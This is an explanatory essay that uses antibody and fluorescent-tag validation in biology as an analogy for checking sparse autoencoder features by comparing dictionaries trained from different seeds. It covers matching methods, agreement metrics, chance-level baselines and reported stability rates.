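# Agreement between independently trained sparse autoencoders as a check on interpretability claims

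## The second-antibody control in biology and its counterpart for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI neural networks. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call the full set a dictionary and each of its units a latent. They name each latent after the inputs that make it fire, such as French text or legal citations. A claim that a model internally represents deception may depend on the name given to one latent in one dictionary.

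SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed, a number that has nothing to do with the model under study. Yet Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the seed produces a dictionary with a different set of latents. An obvious precaution is to train several SAEs on the same model and check whether a finding appears in all of them. Cell biologists take a similar precaution. They have to label a protein to see it, and labeling can go wrong, so careful laboratories repeat the measurement with a second label that attaches to the protein differently.

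Neither literature appears to draw this comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) involves both fields, but only because it uses SAEs to analyze a model of antibodies. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how well its parts correspond.

### How a label shows where a protein is

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular site, the epitope, on another molecule. In immunofluorescence, researchers attach a fluorescent dye to an antibody, add it to cells, and infer that the target protein is wherever the cells light up. Researchers also use antibodies in Western blots, which separate a sample's proteins by size before staining them, and in immunoprecipitation, which pulls the target out of a mixture. To use a fluorescent tag instead, researchers join the gene for a fluorescent protein to the gene for the target, so that the cell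 makes the two as a single molecule.

Antibodies mislead mostly by binding to something other than their target. Kahn, Virk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* that the same epitope can occur on other proteins, and the resulting image may still look excellent. Duchêne (2026), in *Better antibodies, better science*, describes the usual sequence as ordering the antibody, obtaining a beautiful signal and drawing conclusions. Tags largely avoid this problem because they are part of the target. However, according to the review *Visualizing the invisible*, fusing a fluorescent protein to a target can destabilise it or send it to the wrong place. It can also make copies of the target clump together, because many fluorescent proteins descend from ancestors that naturally assemble in twos and fours.

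These failures are common. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues tested 614 commercial antibodies against 65 human proteins, and more than half failed in at least one application (*Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, 2023). Biddle, Cooper and colleagues counted 97 of these antibodies that failed in every application tested (*Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, 2026).

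### Five ways to check an antibody

In 2016 a group of protein scientists led by Mathias Uhlén proposed ways to check whether an antibody binds its intended target, in a paper in *Nature Methods*. *Proposal for first validating antibody specificity strategies published* (International Working Group on Antibody Validation, 2016) summarised the proposal as five "conceptual pillars" and recommended that users rely on more than one. The table below lists the five pillars and their weaknesses, which come mostly from *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* (Biddle, Stylianou and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the rating in Kahn and colleagues for how much each strategy reveals about specificity.

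| Strategy | What the researcher does | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Removes or suppresses the target's gene and checks that the signal goes away | Some cells cannot survive the loss, and suppression leaves a residue of signal | High |
| Orthogonal | Measures the target in many samples by a method without antibodies and checks that the two sets of results correlate | RNA levels, a common stand-in, track protein levels imperfectly | Varies |
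| Independent antibody | Repeats the staining with a second antibody that binds a different epitope on the same protein | Sellers often do not disclose the epitope | Medium |
| Tagged expression | Makes cells produce the target with a tag and compares the antibody's signal with the tag's | Cells may overproduce the target, which makes the antibody look more selective than it is | Medium |
| Immunocapture with mass spectrometry | Pulls out whatever the antibody binds and identifies it | Off-target proteins look much like proteins that were attached to the target | Low |

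The working group uses "orthogonal" only for methods that involve no antibody, and it classes the use of a second antibody under "independent antibody". Comparing SAEs resembles the independent-antibody strategy, because a second SAE is the same type of instrument as the first. The orthogonal counterpart would be a method that uses no dictionary, such as a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled examples of the model's internal states.

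*Enhanced validation of antibodies for research applications* (Edfors, Hober and colleagues, 2018) describes two antibodies against the enzyme HNMT that both gave a band of similar size on a Western blot. Judged by those bands alone, the antibodies agreed. But across a panel of cell lines, only the first antibody's band intensity rose and fell with the amount of HNMT measured by mass spectrometry. A proper comparison of the two antibodies also uses several samples, so it would probably have revealed that they disagreed, but not which one was wrong.

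The same ambiguity appears at a larger scale. Edfors and colleagues validated 1,922 antibodies by comparing each with a second antibody. Some comparisons were inconclusive, and they attributed all of these to non-specific staining by the second antibody. A good antibody can therefore fail this test because the one it is compared with is poor.

Independence is also hard to ensure. Companies license and rebrand each other's antibodies, so a scientist who buys two products under different names and finds that they agree may have compared one antibody with itself. Kahn and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing antibody sequences. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed have a similar problem, because they share the model, the training text and the training objective, and can share any errors those produce.

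### Two artefacts and how they came to light

MreB is a bacterial relative of actin, a protein that helps give animal cells their shape. Under the fluorescence microscope, it seemed to form long helices around the inside of rod-shaped bacteria, and these helices came to dominate models of how such cells keep their shape, move and separate their chromosomes. This view began to change in 2011, when three studies found moving patches where earlier work had reported filaments, according to the review *Shedding light on biology of bacterial cells*.

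Swulius and Jensen (2012), in *The Helical MreB Cytoskeleton in Escherichia coli MC1000/pLE7 Is an Artifact*, traced the helices to a fluorescent tag. They studied *E. coli* carrying different versions of MreB using electron cryotomography, which images frozen cells in three dimensions and needs no fluorescent label. MreB formed helices when it had yellow fluorescent protein on its N-terminus, one end of the chain. Untagged MreB at the same levels formed no helices, and neither did MreB with a red fluorescent protein, mCherry, inserted into an internal loop. The helices were real structures in the cells with the N-terminal tag.

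The second case concerns Clp proteases, enzymes that break down other proteins. Many papers had reported that they gather into bright spots in *E. coli*. In *Segregation of molecules at cell division reveals native protein localization* (2012), Landgraf, Okumus and colleagues tested this by measuring differences between sister cells after division. If a cell keeps its molecules in one or two clumps, one daughter tends to inherit far more than the other, whereas scattered molecules divide almost evenly. The Clp proteases were spread uniformly. They then retagged five other proteins that had been reported to form spots, using the fluorescent protein least prone to sticking to itself. The results suggested that the earlier tags had caused those spots too.

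The second label only partly resolved these two cases. In the MreB case, two tags gave different pictures, which was equally consistent with the red tag destroying real helices. Observing untagged MreB settled the matter. In the Clp case, the first step was a method designed not to disturb the protein. Landgraf and colleagues found that many commonly used fluorescent proteins caused severe mislocalisation when attached to targets that assemble into groups of identical units. A laboratory that swapped one of these tags for another could easily have seen the same spots again and taken them as confirmed.

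More recent work suggests that such distortions depend on the pairing of tag and target. Dörner, Gut and colleagues (2025), in *Fluorescent protein and peptide tags alter condensate formation and dynamics*, attached 16 different tags to DDX3X, a human protein that gathers in droplets called stress granules when a cell is stressed. Several green and yellow tags made the granules larger, while mCherry and another red tag reduced their number. Two other droplet-forming proteins, G3BP1 and SRRM2, hardly responded to tagging. The team attributes the difference between green and red tags to their ancestry, because many of the green tags derive from one original protein and probably share its physical properties. Tags with a common ancestor can therefore agree because they distort in the same way. Dörner and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of roughly 500 human proteins, in which about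 20% appeared in different places depending on whether the researchers used antibodies or fluorescent tags.

### How well the controls predict performance

Ayoubi and colleagues provide the best data on how far a control can be trusted. They used knockout cells as their reference, testing each antibody on a cell line that makes the target protein and on a copy of that line without the gene, to see whether the signal disappeared in the copy. They then looked up how the manufacturer had validated each antibody before recommending it.

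For Western blots, the manufacturer's validation method made little difference. Of the antibodies that manufacturers recommended on orthogonal evidence, 80% could detect the target, compared with 89% of those recommended on genetic evidence. These figures appear to include antibodies that also detect other proteins. Only 44% of all 578 antibodies recommended for Western blots detected the target alone. The method made a much larger difference for immunofluorescence, where 38% of the antibodies with orthogonal support passed, compared with 80% of those with genetic support.

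The 80% figure comes from 16 of 20 antibodies, and genetic validation had an advantage because the reference test was also genetic. The orthogonal figure may understate how well that method works, because many vendors define it more loosely than the working group does. Biddle and colleagues note in their 2026 study that these vendors count a comparison between cell lines known to contain the protein and cell lines known to lack it. Even so, more than half of the antibodies approved this way failed, so the control is a poor one for that use.

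Ayoubi and colleagues report no separate figure for the second-antibody strategy. The remaining evidence is the "medium" rating, which is an expert judgement, and the count of 1,922 antibodies that passed, which doesn't show how many of them a knockout would have rejected. Biologists have therefore not established an error rate on this dataset for the control that most resembles a comparison of SAEs.

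Although the second-antibody control is a recommended standard, biologists use it less than its reputation suggests. In a 2026 study, Biddle and colleagues searched the published literature for uses of antibodies that had failed every test, and could judge the validation status of 760 papers. Only 120 reported any validation of the kinds the working group described, and only one of those used an independent antibody. Because these papers all used bad antibodies, the sample probably understates how common good practice is elsewhere. In the same team's survey of 107 researchers, 24 said that they had used independent antibodies for validation.

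### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, its activation vector, and every layer of the model changes that list. On the standard account, the positions in the list (neurons) don't each stand for one property, because of superposition. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression* (2024) summarises the idea this way: a single neuron takes part in encoding several features, and a single feature spreads over several neurons. A "feature" here is a property that the model itself represents. Superposition lets a model represent more features than it has neurons.

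An SAE is meant to separate the mixed features by spreading them across more units. In a typical case described by MIT News, an SAE expands 480 neurons in a protein model into about 20,000 units. The extra units would achieve nothing on their own, so the SAE is also constrained to activate only a few of them at once.

The calculation has three steps. The encoder compares the activation vector x with each latent's encoder direction and produces a score. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. Finally the decoder multiplies each surviving score by that latent's decoder direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. In symbols, with E and D for the matrices of encoder and decoder directions and b and c for constant offsets:

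z = rule(Ex + b), and x̂ = Dz + c

Two versions of the rule matter most. A ReLU SAE replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Nothing in that forces the scores to be few, so training minimises a loss with two parts, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the scores (the L1 penalty):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

λ sets the weight of the activity penalty relative to accuracy. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores, so it can train on the squared error alone.

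A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Let the activation vector be x = (5, 5), and let the dictionary hold three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the offsets set to zero. Because there are three directions in a two-dimensional space, there are many ways to build x. Here are three, with the loss for λ = 0.1.

| Scores of the three latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of scores | Loss |
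|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | (5, 5) | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 1.25, 0, 6.25 | (5, 5) | 0 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 7 | (4.2, 5.6) | 1 | 7 | 1.70 |

The first two rows both reconstruct x perfectly with different latents, but the second has a lower penalty. A ReLU encoder can produce the second row. With encoder directions (1, −0.75), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 1.25), the raw scores are 1.25, −2.5 and 6.25, and the ReLU sets the negative score to zero. A TopK SAE with k = 1 cannot produce either of the first two rows. If its encoder directions equal its decoder directions, the raw scores are 5, 5 and 7, and it keeps only the 7, which leaves a reconstruction error. Raising λ to 3 also gives the third row a lower loss than the second, 22 compared with 22.5.

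So even with the dictionary fixed, the sparsity rule helps determine which latents appear to be present in an activation. In real training the directions also move, from random starting points in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it is not very surprising that dictionaries vary. Paulo and Belrose saw more variation between seeds with TopK than with ReLU, even at equal sparsity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, separate latents that tend to reappear under new seeds from latents that do not.

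The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, but it has no term for what the model uses in its own computation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's true features.

### Where the pairing holds and where it is weak

Off-target binding has a close counterpart in sparse autoencoders. A latent labeled "French text" that also fires on Spanish has the same defect as an antibody that stains two proteins, and a researcher can look for it in much the same way, by using samples that lack the target.

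Epitopes, the sites on a protein where antibodies bind, have no close counterpart in SAEs. Two antibodies count as independent when they bind different sites on one protein, because an unrelated protein is unlikely to carry both. Two SAEs trained at the same point in a model both read the entire activation vector, so there is no comparable argument that they are unlikely to agree by coincidence.

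Ablating a latent is a less independent check than knocking out a gene. In an ablation, researchers set the latent to zero, or remove its direction from the activations, and observe how the model's output changes. The latent being tested therefore determines what they remove, whereas a knockout's target is identified by its gene, independently of the antibody being tested. If ablation changes the output, the direction matters to the model, but the latent's name may still be wrong. Conversely, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* found that a latent can correlate strongly with a biological concept without giving reliable control over what the model generates. Removing the property itself from the input or the model's training data would be a closer equivalent to a knockout.

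The largest weakness of the analogy is that biologists know what they are looking for before they order the antibody. Edfors and colleagues stress that the five strategies need no prior knowledge of a protein beyond its gene and sequence, but even that is a lot to know. Antibodies do sometimes help to show that a protein exists. *Enhanced Validation of Antibodies Enables the Discovery of Missing Proteins* reports evidence for 56 "missing" proteins, which the genome predicts but nobody had properly detected. Even there, the genome supplied the list of candidates. No such list exists for the features of a language model. When two antibodies agree, they help to show whether each binds a protein already on the list, but agreement between two dictionaries also has to support the claim that there was a feature to find.

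| In biology | For SAEs | How well they pair |
|---|---|---|
| Target: a protein | A feature of the model | Weak. The genome lists candidate proteins in advance; features have no such list. |
| Reagent: an antibody or tag | A latent, with the dictionary as a whole catalogue of reagents | Fair. Makers design an antibody for a chosen target; a latent gets its name after training. |
| Epitope | The latent's encoder direction | Weak. Antibodies can bind separate sites; two SAEs read the same whole vector. |
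| Off-target binding | Firing on inputs that lack the named property | Good. Labelled inputs can expose it. |
| A tag that moves or clumps its target | A training objective that merges or splits features | Partial. The tag changes the cell; the SAE changes only the description of the model. |
| Knockout of the gene | Ablation of the latent | Weak. The latent under test defines what the researcher removes. |
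| Second antibody | Second dictionary | Fair. Both repeat the measurement with the same type of instrument, but two dictionaries usually have more in common. |
| Method without antibodies | Method without a dictionary, such as a probe | Good. Neither inherits the faults of the instrument it checks. |

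## How latents are matched and how much agreement chance would produce

To tell whether two dictionaries agree, a researcher must find which latent in the second, if any, corresponds to a given latent in the first. The researcher also needs to know how similar the best candidate would be if the two dictionaries had nothing in common.

### Why a latent's number is no guide

Latent 512 in one dictionary usually has nothing to do with latent 512 in another. Paulo and Belrose explain this with a "shuffled" SAE, which is a trained SAE whose latents have been renumbered, with each keeping its encoder direction, offset and decoder direction. The decoder sums the latents' contributions, so their order doesn't affect the reconstruction of any input. The training loss is therefore unchanged, and nothing in training favours one order over another.

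When two SAEs start from the same weights, matching latents can have the same number. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), researchers retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, with a new seed and a new data order. More than 99.5% of the latents still had their best match at the same number. The paper measures how far each latent has turned from the latent with the same number in a base dictionary, so both runs probably started from that dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar reason for another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs' developers told them that the whole collection had used the same initialisation seed.

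### Finding the match

The simplest method, maximum cosine, matches each latent in dictionary A to the latent in dictionary B whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Several latents in A can have the same match in B.

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, rules that out. It pairs each latent in A with a different latent in B, and of all the possible pairings it finds the one with the highest total cosine. The two methods give different answers for these made-up dictionaries of three latents each:

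| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Matching by maximum cosine pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three cosines exceed 0.7, the usual threshold for calling a latent shared, so dictionary A appears to have no orphans.

The Hungarian algorithm can use B1 only once. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.95 = 2.05. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.95 = 2.40, the highest total of the six possible pairings. A1's match is then below the threshold, so A1 counts as an orphan even though its cosine with B1 is 0.90. An orphan under one-to-one matching may therefore have a close counterpart that the algorithm assigned to a different latent.

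Maximum cosine has a different weakness: its result depends on which autoencoder the search starts from. Starting from B, the best cosines are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, so only two of the three latents count as shared.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if its cosine exceeds the threshold and neither latent has any other partner above the threshold. In the example, only A3 and B3 qualify. The same table of cosines can therefore give a share of 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the rule.

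The choice between maximum cosine and Hungarian matching has mattered much less with real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents matched was essentially the same under either method. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that each method matched and found an overlap of 0.978 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either). Most latents that have a close counterpart evidently do not share it with another latent.

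Computing time is a reason to prefer maximum cosine. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling the width makes it take about eight times as long. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), one comparison of dictionaries with 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor. That is practical for three seeds but awkward for the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained.

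Both methods require a decision about how to treat negative cosines. Song and colleagues ignore the sign, so two latents that point in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* keeps the sign for SAEs and ignores it only for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. Keeping the sign seems better for SAEs because a latent's score is never negative, so latents with opposite decoder directions push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

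Comparing decoder directions alone can also mislead, because two latents with the same decoder direction can still fire on different text. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Co-activation matching compares when and how strongly latents fire. The researcher runs both SAEs on the same held-out text and records every latent's score on every token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher then matches each latent in A to the latent in B whose scores correlate most strongly with its own. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), a study of how far researchers can compress the stored activations that SAEs train on, requires a correlation above 0.9. In that study, retraining with the same seed and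 identical data reproduced every latent exactly, so any shortfall from 100% agreement must come from whatever the researcher changed.

Co-activation matching is closer to how researchers use latents, since they name a latent after the text that makes it fire. But the result depends on the sample of text, and a latent that fires on a handful of tokens gives an unreliable correlation. *How Small Can We Go?* leaves out latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which removes about 60% of the dictionary. The agreement it measures rises with this cutoff, so an agreement percentage means little without the cutoff.

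### Turning matches into a score

Four scores are commonly used to measure agreement. The easiest to interpret is the share of latents whose similarity to their match is above a threshold. In the example, this share was 100% by maximum cosine and 67% by Hungarian matching.

The mean maximum cosine averages each latent's highest cosine, without applying a threshold. It is 0.90 from A to B and 0.82 from B to A. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) computes the measure in both directions and averages the results.

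The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is the equivalent for one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries with F latents each and decoder directions a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, Song and colleagues define it as

PW-MCC = (1/F) × max over π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where π runs over all the ways of pairing each latent in A with a different latent in B. In the example it is 2.40 / 3 = 0.80. Despite the name, it compares directions and does not use the correlation between activations.

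Reappearance probability belongs to a single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one SAE as the anchor, train N more with new seeds, and count how many of the N dictionaries contain a latent whose decoder cosine with latent i is at least θ, normally 0.7. Their estimate is

p̂ᵢ = (number of dictionaries with such a latent) / N

They call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The estimate needs many seeds because, if the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18 with eight new dictionaries and about 0.05 with the 95 they used.

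The mean of p̂ᵢ over all latents is the average share above the threshold, but the individual values also show how consistently each latent reappears, which a single pair of dictionaries cannot show. An average share of 50% could mean that half of the latents always reappear and half never do, or that every latent reappears half of the time. Only in the first case could a researcher keep a reliable half.

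### How a mean of 0.8 can go with a share of 50%

A paper that reports a mean cosine of 0.8 and one that reports that 50% of matched pairs have a cosine above 0.7 may have found the same thing, even if one calls it high consistency and the other calls it low. Both figures would be correct if half of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half had 0.65. If every pair instead had a cosine of 0.80, the mean would be the same but the share above 0.7 would be 100%.

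The mean cosine of matched pairs only loosely constrains the share of pairs above 0.7. The first version of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) sorted 16,383 matched pairs into bins by cosine, and about 83% fell between 0.58 and 1. Given those bins and a mean of 0.80, the share above 0.7 could be anywhere from roughly half to 83%.

The choice of score can greatly change how much SAEs appear to agree. Jedryszek and Crook calculated several scores for the same dictionaries, which they trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting the mean maximum cosine was 0.48, and 48% of the latents had a maximum cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared under the stricter rule that encoder and decoder matchings must agree.

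The percentage of latents that are shared also depends on the denominator. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the strictly shared latents made up 12.5% of the whole dictionary but 22.5% of the "alive" latents. They count a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. *How Small Can We Go?* instead counts a latent as alive if it fires often enough, so percentages of alive latents from the two papers are not comparable.

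### The chance level for random directions

Every latent has a best match even in an unrelated dictionary, and the cosine of that match will be above zero because it is the highest of many. The number of dimensions d and the number of latents F determine how far above zero it is.

The cosine between a latent in A and a random direction in B averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the size of the activation vectors. This is because the squared cosines between the random direction and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. For GPT-2 small, d is 768 and the standard deviation is 0.036. When d is large, the cosines closely follow a bell curve.

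Now search through F random directions for the highest cosine. The probability that a bell-curve variable lies more than t standard deviations above its mean falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about F × e^(−t²/2) of the directions will lie beyond t. That number drops to one when t = √(2 ln F). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the chance level:

chance level ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, ln F is 9.70, and √(2 × 9.70 / 768) is about 0.16. This approximation is slightly too high because e^(−t²/2) overstates the tail of the bell curve. A more careful calculation gives about 0.14.

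| Dimensions (d) | Latents (F) | Approximate chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.39 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 0.19 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 |
| 768 | 131,072 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 |

Width has little effect, because the chance level depends on width only through its logarithm. Dimension matters much more, so the same cosine can indicate different amounts of agreement beyond chance in different models. The early research update *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* described maximum cosines with peaks near 0.3 and 1. A cosine of 0.3 is no better than chance in 128 dimensions, but it would be about twice the chance level in 768.

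Researchers can also measure the chance level instead of calculating it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, runs its Hungarian matching on two random dictionaries of the same size as the trained ones. An advantage of this method is that the chance level accounts for the one-to-one rule.

Chance raises the mean maximum cosine but has almost no effect on the share of latents whose best match has a cosine above 0.7. In GPT-2 small, random directions would give a mean of 0.16, so only the part of a 0.3 mean above that level needs explaining. The probability that a random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine above 0.7 with a given latent is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and it remains negligible after a search through 16,384 directions. Random directions therefore cannot explain any of the shares that researchers report at that threshold.

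### Stricter comparisons for trained dictionaries

Exceeding the similarity expected between random directions is a weak test, because trained dictionaries do not point in random directions. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE trained to reconstruct them will concentrate its latents where the variation is greatest. Two dictionaries could therefore have similar directions even if no latent in one corresponds to a particular latent in the other.

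Gerasimov and colleagues measured this crowding with effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions occupies. It was about 80% of d for stable latents and 59% to 65% for unstable ones. Using 62% of 768 dimensions in the formula raises the chance level from 0.16 to 0.20, still far below 0.7. But if 16,384 random directions were confined to only 20 dimensions, a typical best match would have a cosine of about 0.74 and would pass as a shared latent.

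One possible control is to rotate one dictionary at random and match again. Rotation preserves the angles between that dictionary's latents, and therefore any clusters and near-duplicates, and destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. But a completely random rotation also moves the latents away from the directions in which the activations vary, so it removes the crowding that the control should preserve. A better version would rotate only among directions with similar variance.

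Another control is to train SAEs with different seeds on artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones but no other structure. Any agreement between these SAEs would come from the covariance and the training procedure, so only agreement beyond that level between SAEs trained on real activations would be evidence of features. Researchers don't appear to use either control regularly.

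Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related test by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and SAE settings. Across a wide range of thresholds, a much smaller proportion of latents was stable than in SAEs on the trained GPT-2, which had a large stable group. This is much better evidence than a comparison with random directions, because the SAEs on the random model went through the same training. It doesn't fully replace the Gaussian control, since a random GPT-2's activations probably have a different covariance from the trained model's, and that alone could change how well the dictionaries agree.

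Co-activation needs its own chance level, because latents from two SAEs run on the same text may fire together without having similar directions. SAEs with random decoders can provide it. Their decoder directions stay at their starting values while the rest of the SAE is trained to use them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such SAEs as baselines, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains five of them alongside its five ordinary SAEs.

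### Reconstruction settles long before dictionaries agree

The chance level matters most for SAEs that have not trained for long. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked the mean maximum cosine between seeds throughout training and compared it with the value for random dictionaries. Liu calculated that value from the exact statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and it matched simulations to within 0.03% in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

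The main experiment used a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. A researcher who stopped training when the loss flattened would have concluded that the SAEs found nothing reproducible.

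*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests why the loss is a poor guide. In its experiments, the loss also levelled off early, while the decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. An SAE with many more directions than dimensions can apparently reconstruct activations fairly well by learning when to use the directions it already has. Two SAEs at this stage have different directions mainly because they started with different ones.

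Liu extended the work to three language models, Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, dictionaries had seemed reproducible only below a threshold width. With enough training, dictionaries of every width tested reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value, and the threshold disappeared. Some apparent effects of width may therefore be effects of training time, because wide dictionaries can take longer to settle.

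These multiples are hard to compare across models because their chance levels differ. On the arithmetic model the random value was about 0.30, so even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and a random value of roughly 0.11, so 4.5 times chance is a mean cosine of about 0.5. The larger multiple goes with the lower cosine. Reporting the raw score with the chance level avoids this confusion.

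A high score can also be temporary. Some training recipes "resample" dead latents, giving new starting directions to latents that have stopped firing. With resampling, agreement on the arithmetic model jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of SAEs trained without it. Resampling often points dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and two SAEs may well do badly on the same inputs, which would explain the jump. Liu treats it as an artefact of training. Shared starting weights cause a similar problem, because the random-direction formula assumes that the dictionaries began with nothing in common. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines an SAE design in which every seed starts with the same decoder, so agreement is perfect before training begins. Plotting agreement over the whole of training would reveal both problems, which can be missed if only the final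 score is reported.

Liu's related study, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, examined SAEs trained on stored activations with limited computing power. The SAEs could look fully trained judging by reconstruction while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement in when the latents fired and what they did lagged behind. The study recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder agreement relative to chance, and activation agreement on held-out text together, along with a check against known features or effects on the model.

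It also treats the scores for different pairs of seeds as dependent. Nine SAEs make 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them, so one unusual SAE affects eight scores. An error bar computed as if the pairs were 36 independent experiments will usually be too narrow.

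## How much dictionaries from different seeds agree

In the best-known measurement, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (one of the blocks that process each token separately) in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Under a strict rule that tests both encoder and decoder directions, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. This figure is the same in the paper's first version, from January 2025, and the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference.

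The matched pairs formed two fairly distinct groups. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 when matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner, and 0.33 when it gave different partners.

### Some latents nearly always reappear and others almost never do

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and found that about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that goes to zero. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new dictionary, only 0.58⁸ of them, or about 1.3%, would have no match after eight. A large group of latents must therefore have a very low chance of reappearing. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the latents that matched at least once have a match in any given dictionary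 about 65% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears in dictionaries trained from other seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, kept 64 of them active per token, and trained on 1 billion tokens of web text, in the same order for all seeds. Of the latents, 52.2% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 9.8% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

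The remaining 38% of latents fall in between. The average reappearance probability over the whole dictionary was about 0.75, which implies an average of 0.60 to 0.67 for this middle group. If a researcher trains one extra SAE to check one of these latents, the latent could easily reappear or fail to reappear. A second seed is much more informative about the other 62%, but one comparison cannot show which group a latent belongs to.

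### Agreement falls as more latents fire at once

Gerasimov and colleagues varied k, the number of active latents per token, and left everything else unchanged:

| k | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Raising k, the limit on the number of active latents, improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that when k is low, less of the dictionary depends on the seed. With k = 1, each latent has to reconstruct a whole group of activations alone, so its direction has to stay close to the centre of that group. When many latents are active together, one can change direction slightly and the others can compensate.

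Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested much higher values of k. They trained dictionaries from three seeds at each setting on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, with 8,192 latents and 1 billion tokens, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. The stable share was 64.2% at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

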